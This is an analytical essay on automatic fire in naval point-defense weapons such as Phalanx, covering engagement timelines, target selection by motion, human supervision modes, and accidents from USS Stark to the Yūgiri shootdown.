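# Automatic fire in point defense: why militaries accept it and whether it marks a limit on delegation

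## What point defense is and what the machine decides

Point defense protects one ship, vehicle or site against weapons that are about to hit it, such as anti-ship missiles, rockets, artillery shells and drones. Area defense covers a wider region, such as a city or a border. Point-defense weapons work at short range, after the outer defenses have missed or had no chance to fire. On a warship, the weapon is usually a close-in weapon system, which is a fast-firing gun or a launcher of small missiles. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from a US Navy research center, describes these systems as built for automated responses faster than human reactions. Similar guns protect bases on land, and smaller launchers protect tanks.

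Many of these weapons can fire without a person approving each shot. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts missile defense among the autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use and broadly accept. Point defense is therefore the usual exception in arguments about machines and lethal force. It is still unsettled whether that exception has a clear limit or whether the reasons for it also apply to other weapons.

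*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the technique to the Mark 56, a system that Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory invented during World War II, and finds that the operating principle has not changed since. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001), written for the Johns Hopkins laboratory that engineered much of the US Navy's ship defense, credits the missile attacks that sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 and HMS Sheffield in 1982 with spurring the Navy's close-in guns and missiles.

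The number of countries that own such weapons depends on what one counts. The best dated estimate, from SIPRI in 2017, is that at least 89 countries had automatic air defense systems. But SIPRI's map labels this group "automatic or semi-automatic", so some of the 89 may own nothing that fires without approval. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) counted only systems with a supervised automatic mode and gave a figure of "at least 30" countries, including some that only had such a system in development. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, in Foreign Affairs, still gives the lower figure, apparently as a restatement and not a new count. Neither survey establishes how often these countries switch their weapons to automatic.

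### The steps of an engagement

Every engagement follows the same steps. A sensor detects an object and measures it repeatedly to produce a track, which is an estimate of the object's position, course and speed. The defenders classify the object as a threat or not, assign a weapon to it, fire, and check whether they destroyed it.

FAS's *Introduction*, a chapter of a naval weapons course hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a manual engagement. A cruiser is 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast when its receiver picks up a radar emission and matches it in a stored library to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. The ship's long-range radar adds distance and bearing, and a second radar adds height. Then the aircraft's radar stops searching and locks onto a single target, the usual sign of an imminent launch. The tactical action officer, who controls the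 ship's weapons in the captain's absence, judges that this shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement. The officer picks a surface-to-air missile, the computer calculates where it will meet the aircraft, and the officer authorizes the launch. The ship's sensors then confirm that the aircraft has been destroyed.

Machines do much of the work even here, but an officer interprets what the aircraft is trying to do, chooses a weapon, and gives permission to fire, with minutes to do so.

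An automatic system replaces the interpretation with a test of motion. SIPRI found that air defense systems generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity. The computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path leads to the defended point, and whether its speed lies within preset limits. These properties make up the object's kinematic signature. The limits help define the weapon's engagement envelope, which is the space and the range of speeds and heights within which it may fire. Larger missile defense systems often add IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which an aircraft identifies itself as friendly. IFF can confirm only friends, so an aircraft that doesn't reply remains unidentified. Close-in weapons seldom have IFF. When several threats arrive together, a close-in weapon generally engages the most imminent one first.

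Before any of this, the computer has to decide whether the object is real. Waves, rain and coastline all reflect radar energy, and a chance series of these echoes can look like a missile. Many surveillance radars therefore declare a track only after four contacts line up within seven scans. If the antenna turns once every five seconds, the fourth contact comes at least fifteen seconds after the first, which is dangerously long against a fast missile. A looser rule is faster but produces more false tracks.

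Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, describe how engineers eased this trade-off on US aircraft carriers. Their radars measure an object's closing speed directly, from the Doppler shift of the echo, and real objects give consistent speeds where clutter does not. Two contacts with closely matching speeds can be enough. For something very fast and very near, one will do. Each new track then carries a quality score based on how many false tracks the surrounding clutter should produce:

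score = log₁₀ (1 / expected false tracks per hour)

A score of 3 means one phantom per thousand hours. Thomas and colleagues require the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years", and since eleven years is about 100,000 hours, that would mean a score of 5 or more if every phantom drew fire. When a track starts below the required quality, the system waits for further contacts and weighs each one by the probability that it matched the track by accident:

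P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

A is the size of the window in which a contact counts as a match, G is the size of the self-defense region, and N is the number of contacts the radar picks up in that region on one scan. If the window is a thousandth of the region and there are 20 contacts, P is about 2 percent. The system fires automatically only when the score is good enough.

This careful engineering keeps the ship from shooting at something that isn't there, but it does much less to keep the ship from shooting at a friendly object, since a friendly aircraft produces an excellent track.

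### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

The modes differ in who performs the later steps.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Sensors, with crew watching | Sensors | Sensors |
| Track | Computer and crew | Computer | Computer |
| Classify | Officer | Computer proposes, person confirms | Computer, by preset rules |
| Assign a weapon | Officer | Computer proposes, person confirms | Computer |
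| Fire | Officer orders it | Person approves each target | Computer, unless an operator stops it |
| Assess the result | Crew, from sensor data | Computer and crew | Computer |

Labels vary in practice. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a page from a US Navy training manual, uses "manual" for a mode of the Phalanx gun in which the computer does everything up to a "recommend fire" signal and the operator then fires. By the division above, that mode is semi-automatic. The same page covers the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), software that connects the radars, guns, missiles and decoys of ships that lack the larger Aegis system. SSDS can recommend when to engage, or it can fire the weapons and launch the decoys by itself. Both modes use the same sensors and weapons, and differ in whether the last step waits for a person.

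That wait is for per-target approval, a person's decision to fire at one particular target. Automatic operation removes this approval but keeps an earlier decision. As Whitely describes the SSDS, operators first enter the rules under which the system may engage, semi-automatically or automatically, and then monitor the system as it applies them. The Navy calls these rules doctrine, and Thomas and colleagues list the engagement decision as "via doctrine" in a table of which component does what. Somebody has therefore decided, perhaps hours before, that the ship will shoot at anything that moves in a certain way inside a certain space.

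Whitely illustrates the sequence with an invented night attack on three amphibious ships. The officers load their rules earlier in the evening. When an aircraft leaves the commercial traffic pattern, its label changes from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile", and then to "positive hostile" once missiles separate from it. The officers engage in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship, outside the data network, survives because its system automatically shoots down a missile that got past the other defenses. The system's own developers wrote the story, including its good outcome, so it shows how they meant crews to use the modes but is not evidence of how the modes perform.

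Under "full automation" in this field, a person still decides to activate the system and can usually stop it. SIPRI reports that all air defense systems are meant to run under the supervision of a commander who switches the system on, watches it and can halt it at any time. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" approves each target. A supervised weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon system under the US definition that Allen quotes, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input.

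The operator's power to stop the weapon limits how long a malfunction lasts, but gives much less protection to the first thing the weapon wrongly shoots at. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators have so little time that they may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, only the next one. They also point out that operators are on the ship or base with the weapon, so they can override it at the hardware level if the software fails or an enemy hacks it.

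### The time budget

The case for automatic fire rests on how little time a defender has, and for a ship the arithmetic is simple. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The engineering site RF Essentials gives the distance at which it comes into view as

d = √(2kRh₁) + √(2kRh₂)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile, and k is 4/3, a correction for the slight downward bending of radar beams in air. With the heights in meters and the distance in kilometers, the constants collapse to

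d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

For an antenna 20 meters up, a missile flying at 4 meters comes over the horizon about 27 km away. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes 30 seconds. A gun with a range of 1.5 km can hit the slower missile only in the last 5 seconds of its flight and the faster one only in the last 1.7 seconds.

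A taller mast adds little warning time, because detection distance grows with the square root of antenna height. Raising the antenna from 20 to 30 meters adds about 4 km, or less than five seconds against the fast missile. These figures assume good conditions. Near coasts, Whitely notes, unusual propagation and clutter from the land make detection harder. The system also needs some of the available time to build a track and launch. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British ground-based missile system, during which the fast missile travels 5.4 km.

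Scharre and Horowitz write that in the situations where militaries use automatic modes, people could not physically approve every engagement and still defend effectively. For the gun, these numbers seem to support that claim. If an operator takes two seconds to respond to a "recommend fire" signal, it is already too late to stop the fast missile. Approving the target earlier, while it is still 20 km out, does not seem to solve the problem, because the gun exists for missiles that get through the outer defenses, and nobody knows which ones those are until the outer defenses have missed.

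The claim is weaker for longer-range weapons. A single subsonic missile leaves a minute and a half, and a trained crew with interceptors ready could plausibly approve a launch in that time. But if six supersonic missiles cross the horizon together, the crew has five seconds for each. A saturation attack works this way, by sending more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. Whether there is time for approval therefore depends on the speed of the threat, the reach of the defending weapon and the size of the raid, so the same ship can have time in one attack but not in another. This is a good argument for having an automatic mode, but a weaker one for leaving it on.

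### Five conditions

Scharre and Horowitz describe the existing use of automatic fire as very narrow. The weapons defend occupied vehicles and bases, and they target objects, not people. Humans supervise them in real time but don't have time to approve each target. Scharre and Horowitz contrast these weapons with loitering munitions, which circle over a broad area until they find a target in a general class and then dive into it. This comparison leads to five questions to ask about any weapon that fires without approval for each target.

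1. Is the target an object, such as a missile or a radar, and not a person?
2. Is the purpose defense against an attack?
3. Is there no time for a person to approve each target?
4. Are the area and the duration of automatic operation narrow?
5. Can an operator stop the weapon?

The first question is harder to answer for aircraft, which Scharre and Horowitz list with missiles and rockets among the objects these systems engage, because an aircraft may have people in it. A gun that fires on anything approaching fast and low meets the condition when it fires at a cruise missile but in effect fails it when it fires at a piloted jet on the same course, and its computer may be unable to tell the two apart.

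## Phalanx: a ship's gun that selects targets by their motion

Phalanx is the US Navy's main close-in gun and the clearest example of a weapon that picks its targets by how they move. It combines a six-barreled 20 mm Gatling gun, two radars and a computer on one mount. Kunstmann calls it the standard point-defense system across the fleet.

### Why the Navy built it

Until 1967, naval air defense mostly meant shooting down piloted aircraft. In October of that year, two small Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with three Soviet-designed Styx missiles. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the sinking caused a panic among navies because warships had no defense against a small, fast, low-flying missile and even a small country could operate one. The loss sped up work that the U.S. Navy had already begun. The Navy had first tested a short-range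 defensive missile, an adapted Sea Sparrow, eight months earlier.

General Dynamics automated a gun design that the US Army already used against aircraft. A prototype went aboard USS King in 1973, production started in 1978, and the gun entered service in 1980. The first ship to carry it was the carrier Coral Sea according to NavWeaps, but the carrier America according to FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*.

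Sea-skimming missiles soon made point defense harder. In the 1982 Falklands War, French-built Exocets hit several British ships. The US Navy responded by mounting an updated Phalanx on a retired destroyer, the Stoddard, and testing it for a year against many kinds of targets, some with live warheads.

### From detection to cease-fire

Phalanx needs only electric power, cooling water, the ship's heading and a clear circle of deck 5.5 meters across from its ship. It can take data from Aegis, the larger combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, but it also works alone, so it can keep working when other defenses fail. But its computer may then have only its own radar measurements to use. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx does not recognize IFF replies, so a friendly aircraft cannot identify itself to the gun.

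The search antenna turns 90 times a minute, so it scans each direction every two-thirds of a second and can make four successive contacts in two seconds. The computer, which can process up to six threats at a time, starts a track, compares it with its threat rules and gives it a priority. A second, more precise radar then locks on, and the gun opens fire once the target is in range.

NavWeaps gives approximate distances for these steps. The times below are simple arithmetic for a missile flying straight at the ship.

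| Step | Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search radar picks up the missile | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile comes within effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |

These distances are rough because FAS lists the gun's range as "Classified", but they fit the Navy's training manual, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, which allows less than a minute between detecting a cruise missile and engaging it. The interval in the table is about 50 seconds for the slower missile and a third of that for the faster one.

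The gun seems to open fire well before its bullets are fully effective, which probably gives the radar time to correct the aim. Most gun computers predict where the target will be when the shells arrive and point the gun there, but they cannot detect a miss caused by wind, barrel wear or a slightly misaligned radar. Phalanx's tracking radar measures the outgoing bullets as well as the target. The computer compares the two and moves the gun until they meet, a method called closed-loop spotting. This corrects the error whatever its cause. If the bullets pass 3 meters to the left of a missile 1 km away, for example, the gun has to swing right by 3/1,000 of a radian, or about 0.17 degrees.

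NavWeaps adds that the third bullet is usually on target, but this correction is unlikely to be the reason. At 75 rounds a second, the third bullet leaves less than 0.03 seconds after the first, which has gone only about 30 meters. A bullet would take about 0.9 seconds to cover 1 km even without air resistance, and the gun fires nearly 70 more in that time. The correction more plausibly improves the aim over a second or so of firing.

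The bullets are heavy metal penetrators with no explosive. They destroy a missile by setting off its warhead or by tearing the airframe so badly that the airstream breaks it up. The computer counts a target as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it comes apart. The gun then stops firing or turns to the next threat.

Ammunition tightly limits how long the gun can fire. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire, and the earliest version took 10 to 30 minutes to reload. The gun's fire is less confined in space, since bullets that miss can fly 5.5 km, more than three times their effective range.

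### Automatic and manual modes

The crew can run the gun from a panel in the combat information center, where officers direct the ship's weapons, or from a second panel near the mount. According to the training manual, the operator can use an override to disengage a target in automatic mode. In manual mode, the gun only recommends firing. FAS notes that on later versions the ship's command system can control the gun's mode and doctrine, so officers can set its rules together with those of the ship's other weapons.

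How useful the override is depends on the target's speed and what the operator already knows about it. The tracking radar locks on about 5.5 km before the gun opens fire, a distance that a missile covers in nearly 20 seconds at 300 m/s and about 6 seconds at 900 m/s. An operator can stop the gun in that time if they already know that a track is a friendly aircraft, but may well be too late if they first have to identify it, for instance by radio. Nearly 20 seconds would also let a prepared operator approve a shot at a single subsonic missile, which is presumably one reason the gun has a manual mode.

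### How motion serves as evidence

According to NavWeaps, the Phalanx computer discards objects moving away from the ship, checks whether each remaining object could, given its heading and speed, maneuver to hit the ship, and engages only objects travelling between a minimum and a maximum speed, both of which the operator can adjust.

All three tests measure danger. Inferring hostility from danger is reasonable because an anti-ship missile has to approach the ship, usually at high speed. Its builders can shrink its radar echo or make it weave, but they cannot remove the approach, so motion is harder to disguise than appearance or a radio signal. The inference can still be wrong, because harmless objects sometimes approach ships too.

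The geometry rests on the closest point of approach, the smallest distance at which an object on its present course would pass the defended point. Let r be the object's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. Then

miss distance = |r × v| / |v|

The term |r × v| equals |r| |v| sin θ, where θ is the angle between the object's course and the line joining it to the ship. Dividing by the speed leaves |r| sin θ, which is the part of the distance that lies to the side of the course. On a flat surface, with r = (x, y) and v = (u, w), the cross product is simply |xw − yu|. The time until the closest approach is

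t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and a negative answer means that the object is already moving away. Phalanx's exact calculation is not public, but any test of whether something is going to hit the ship has to do much the same work.

Three invented tracks show how far this goes. In each case the ship is at the origin and distances are in meters.

A missile is 5 km east of the ship and flies due west at 300 m/s, so r = (5,000, 0) and v = (−300, 0). The cross product of r and v is 0, so the miss distance is also 0. The missile will hit the ship in 16.7 seconds.

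An aircraft is 5 km east and 2 km north of the ship, flying due west at 250 m/s, so r = (5,000, 2,000) and v = (−250, 0). The cross product is |5,000 × 0 − 2,000 × (−250)| = 500,000, and dividing by the speed of 250 m/s gives a miss distance of 2,000 meters, which the aircraft will reach in 20 seconds.

A friendly aircraft 5 km east of the ship flies straight back to it at 150 m/s, so r = (5,000, 0) and v = (−150, 0). Its miss distance is 0, the same as the missile's, and it arrives in 33 seconds.

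Geometry cannot distinguish the friendly aircraft from the missile. A minimum speed of 200 m/s would exclude the aircraft, and a height limit might exclude it if it came in high. But an aircraft returning low at 250 m/s would still qualify as a target. The crew then has to protect it by taking the gun out of automatic mode, using the override, or keeping friendly aircraft off such courses.

The passing aircraft is also at some risk, because the path test includes objects that *could* turn toward the ship. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 2 g has a turning radius of about 3.2 km. It can turn directly onto the ship from its starting position, but ten seconds later it is too close to make the turn. A generous allowance for maneuver covers missiles that weave, but it also covers more passing aircraft. The Block 1A upgrade added software for targets that turn hard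 or dive, but it is unknown whether the upgrade also widened this allowance.

The likelihood that a track passing the gun's tests is a missile depends on what else is in the air. Suppose that every attacking missile passes all the tests and that one friendly flight in 500 does. If a ship meets one missile for every 5 friendly flights, the odds are 100 to 1 that a track that passes is a missile. If the ship is near a busy air base and meets one missile for every 5,000 friendly flights, the odds are 10 to 1 that the track is friendly. The gun applies the same rule in both places, so the officer who switches it to automatic has to supply the knowledge of local traffic that its computer lacks.

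Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because the speed limits, the miss distance that counts as a threat, the allowance for maneuver and any height limit are all secret. NavWeaps lists no height test, although the training manual describes the aircraft that Phalanx engages automatically as "high-speed, low-level".

### Why a narrow rule is easier to test

A rule about motion has only a few inputs, all physical quantities. Testers could simulate every combination of 20 distances, 20 speeds, 20 heights and 36 headings in 288,000 runs, which a computer could manage. They would know the right answer in each case, because it follows from the rule. They could also infer, to some extent, the results for values they hadn't simulated, since a missile at 305 m/s behaves much like one at 300.

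Live firing then shows whether the real radar and gun match the simulation. NavWeaps reports that during trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. In other trials, the gun shot down every missile the Navy fired at a retired destroyer, the Alfred A. Cunningham. Live firing alone could not establish the gun's reliability, because even after thirty successes in a row, the true failure rate could still plausibly be nearly 10 percent. Engineers at the Navy's Dahlgren center combine the two methods, and Kunstmann describes a simulation they adapted to plan and evaluate live firings of close-in weapons.

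Recognition of vehicles or people can't be tested on such a grid. A truck's appearance changes with angle, light, load and camouflage, in more ways than anyone could list. People pose a further problem, because whether it is lawful to attack someone can depend on what that person is doing or intends. A soldier who is trying to surrender may look much like one who isn't. Testers would need to know the right answer to score the machine, and they sometimes couldn't determine it from an image alone.

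Still, tests of Phalanx can show that the gun follows its rule, but not that everything satisfying the rule is hostile. Tests on a grid of single tracks also leave out combinations, such as decoys near a friendly ship or an aircraft towing a target, and the gun has had accidents in both situations.

### What Block 1B changed

Block 1B first went to sea in 1999, aboard USS Underwood. It added an infrared camera and an automatic video tracker, which FAS says let the gun engage small surface craft, helicopters and slow or hovering aircraft by day or night. The camera also helps the radar against some missiles.

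The old rule of selecting targets by their motion works badly for the new targets. A hovering helicopter isn't approaching anything, and an attacking patrol boat can move much like a fishing boat. Helicopters and patrol boats also usually have people aboard. A 2004 US Navy fact file lists "small terrorist aircraft" among the threats, but radar can't determine whether a pilot is a terrorist.

The Navy responded by putting a person back into the decision. According to its fact file, Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, but the Block 1B system for the new threats is "man-in-the-loop". Slow targets leave time for a person to decide. A boat at 20 m/s takes about three minutes to cover 3.7 km, the range at which the gun opens fire on a missile. Lack of time, the strongest reason for automatic fire, therefore doesn't apply in the cases where motion is the weakest evidence of a threat.

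This suggests that the Navy treated fast, closing motion as a real boundary for automatic fire. The evidence would be stronger if the fact file made clear whether the software prevents automatic fire at a boat or the crew simply follows a procedure. The manufacturer's product page, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *20mm M61A1 Gatling Gun*, lists missiles, boats, helicopters and surface mines together. It advertises "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment and doesn't mention the person in the loop. A sales page is weak evidence that the modes have changed, but it shows how easily a description of the gun can omit the distinction between them.

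Phalanx meets all five conditions when used against missiles, though a crew can leave it in automatic mode for far longer than the seconds it spends firing. It fails the condition that the target is an object when used against piloted aircraft or boats with people aboard. Boats also usually leave enough time for a person to approve firing.

### Combat use

Phalanx's best-documented success in combat came on January 30, 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used it to shoot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired into the Red Sea. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official confirmed that distance. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts it at about 1.6 km and the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, the missile was about five seconds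 from the ship. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports no damage or injuries.

Such a close interception was unusual. Destroyers had previously stopped these missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN reporting quoted by TWZ. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) reports more than 40 engagements by Navy destroyers off Yemen since the previous October, and Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes this interception as the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

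The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to explain why the ship had used Phalanx when it carried longer-range weapons. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not say whether the Gravely was the target. It is also not known whether the gun fired automatically. The short distance is consistent with automatic fire, but a crew already tracking the missile could also have fired on the gun's recommendation. Although the episode is good evidence for carrying a last-ditch gun, it only weakly supports the claim that the gun has to fire by itself.

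Phalanx was not used in another close call, apparently in June 2025, when two attack drones came within a mile of USS Thomas Hudner, a destroyer helping to defend Israel. A missile hit the first drone, but by then the second was too close for the ship's missiles. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* reports that the ship's combat management system "decided to engage" with the 5-inch deck gun, whose third shot hit the drone when it was only a few hundred feet away. That wording leaves unclear whether an officer approved the shot.

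The fighting with Iran in 2026 has brought many interceptions but no well-documented kill by Phalanx. USS Bainbridge fired its gun on March 19 during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, but CENTCOM's *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (2026) describes this as a calibration shoot. On May 7, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026) reported that no American ship was hit. Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* says Phalanx guns took part in the defense, but this has not been officially confirmed. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, but the total does not separate the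 gun's kills from those of the ship's other weapons.

Phalanx's combat record is thin, probably because few threats in recent years have got past the outer defenses, as Osborn suggests in *Ocean Warrior Defenses*. One confirmed kill is almost no evidence of how reliable the gun is in combat. The risk to friendly aircraft depends less on how often Phalanx fires than on how many hours it spends in automatic mode while they are nearby, and that figure isn't public.

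## Failures of close-in guns, from USS Stark to USS Missouri

Close-in guns have failed both by not firing at incoming missiles and by firing at targets they should not have. A failure to fire contributed to 37 deaths aboard the frigate USS Stark in 1987. Over the next nine years, mistaken fire hit two American ships and shot down an American aircraft. Switching a gun to automatic makes the first kind of failure less likely and the second more likely.

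### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at Stark, which was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 people and wounded 21, according to Crane (2019) in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*.

The Navy and the House Armed Services Committee each investigated the attack on Stark. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out his opinions and recommendations. The House inquiry produced the *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* treats the Navy's version as more authoritative because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, while the House staff interviewed only enlisted sailors. On their lawyers' advice, Stark's captain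 and three other officers had declined to speak to the House staff.

The ship had plenty of warning. An American radar plane had been reporting the Mirage for about an hour, and at about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. The table combines the Navy's timeline with some details from the Naval Institute.

| Local time | Iraqi aircraft | USS Stark |
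| --- | --- | --- |
| 20:50 | Approaching from the northwest | The gun's operator leaves his console for the toilet |
| 21:02 | On course to pass 7.4 km from the ship; its radar briefly locks on | An operator tells Moncrief the passing distance |
| 21:03 | 80 km away | An operator asks to send a radio warning; Moncrief tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | Turns toward the ship, 60 km away | Nobody notices the turn |
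| 21:07 | Fires the first missile from 42 km | A lookout sees a light and takes it for something on the surface; Moncrief notices the turn |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings; a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | About 19 km away | The crew locks a radar on the aircraft; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

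Part of the crew's mistake was misjudging the aircraft's path. Their closest point of approach of 7.4 km was correct for its course at 21:02. When the pilot turned three minutes later, that distance fell almost to zero, but the crew kept treating him as a passing aircraft for two more minutes.

The gun did nothing during the attack. Sharp found that it was in stand-by throughout and that nobody had put it even into manual mode. The Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported Brindel as saying at the time that the gun was in manual and that he had no time to switch it to automatic. Unnamed officials told the paper that they found this troubling, since a gun in manual should have sounded an alarm. Stand-by would explain why no alarm sounded, although the Naval Institute writes that Phalanx searches for targets even in that mode.

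Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's arc of fire, and Stark never turned to give it a clearer shot. The gun was also known to fail one of its operating tests intermittently, a fault that investigators later traced to a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration in eight weeks. Still, Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Navy allowed Brindel and Moncrief to resign without courts-martial.

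Stark's crew had about four minutes to respond after the aircraft turned and about two after the first launch, so the attack is not good evidence that people are too slow to approve fire. Three days earlier, another Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, and the pilot never turned toward them. The Naval Institute argues that Moncrief should have switched Phalanx to automatic and altered course as soon as the aircraft turned toward Stark.

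Stark's crew therefore had time but did not recognize the threat. The case supports automatic fire for a different reason. An automatic gun still works when the people around it are distracted, and Stark's gun console had been without its operator for almost 20 minutes when the first missile hit.

### Guns that fired wrongly

On October 11, 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso was taking part in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, when rounds from its Phalanx hit the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and wounding another sailor. The usual account is that the gun had already hit the target drone but fired again as the wreck fell toward the sea, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire.

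If that is right, the gun never classified Iwo Jima as a target, and two smaller errors were lethal in combination. A falling drone may take a few seconds to meet the computer's test for a destroyed target, so the gun kept treating the wreck as a threat. None of the computer's known tests covers what lies behind the target, so the people running the exercise had to keep that space clear.

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri while it was shelling Faylakah Island off Kuwait. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from Missouri with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the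 gun malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Three bounced off, and one went through thin metal and across a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

Jarrett's gun fired at a decoy. It did not fire at the Silkworm, which was out of its range, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* explains. Missouri's four Phalanx guns were also in automatic, but none of them fired.

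The Department of Defense says that the malfunction happened "for some reason" and names no faulty part. The label is plausible because a gun with a sensible minimum speed setting should have ignored drifting chaff. If the wind carries a cloud toward a ship at 10 m/s and the ship steams toward the cloud at 10 m/s, they close at 20 m/s, far slower than a missile. But the crew may have set the minimum unusually low, or the radar may have picked up a chaff cartridge in flight before it opened. The cause matters because, if the gun correctly applied a bad rule, the remedy is to change the rule rather than repair a part.

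In the third accident, on June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members survived without serious injuries, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The first explanation was mechanical failure, and the later one was human error. Japan temporarily stopped using live ammunition in exercises.

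A gun that selects targets by motion cannot easily distinguish a towed target from the aircraft towing it, because both fly the same course at the same speed. The aircraft also arrives first, so a gun that ranks threats by urgency will rank it above the target. If the cable is 2 km long and the aircraft flies at 200 m/s, the aircraft passes the ship ten seconds before the target does. The exercise can then depend on one person enabling the gun within those ten seconds, when it will discard the aircraft as moving away and fire at the target. If that person enables it a few seconds too early, the aircraft is still approaching and becomes the preferred target.

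An accident on land killed more people than these three together. In October 2007, a twin-barreled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of control during an exercise at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the South African military later blamed a mechanical failure. If the military is right, the gun never selected the soldiers as targets, so the accident is better evidence of the danger a fast-firing gun poses to people beside it than of the risks of automatic target selection.

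### How one setting trades one error for the other

In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel explained that he kept Stark's gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. This was a reasonable worry in the Persian Gulf in 1987. The Naval Institute reports that Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 anti-ship missions in the previous nine months and passed over American warships every day, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked one.

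A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the situation. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft or missile is hostile, M the harm if the ship fails to stop an attack, and F the harm if the gun fires at something friendly. If the gun always hits what it fires at, automatic mode is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that only deaths count, that an unopposed attack kills 37 people, as it did on Stark, and that a friendly aircraft carries two. Automatic fire then lowers expected deaths if the probability of an attack is above 2/39, or about 5 percent. Iraq had flown 330 missions without attacking an American warship, so the probability for a routine flight was probably well under 1 percent, and keeping the gun out of automatic made sense on most days. But once a pilot has locked his radar on the ship and turned straight toward it,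 the probability is plausibly far above 5 percent. Automatic became the better setting in those last minutes, but Stark's crew left the gun as it was.

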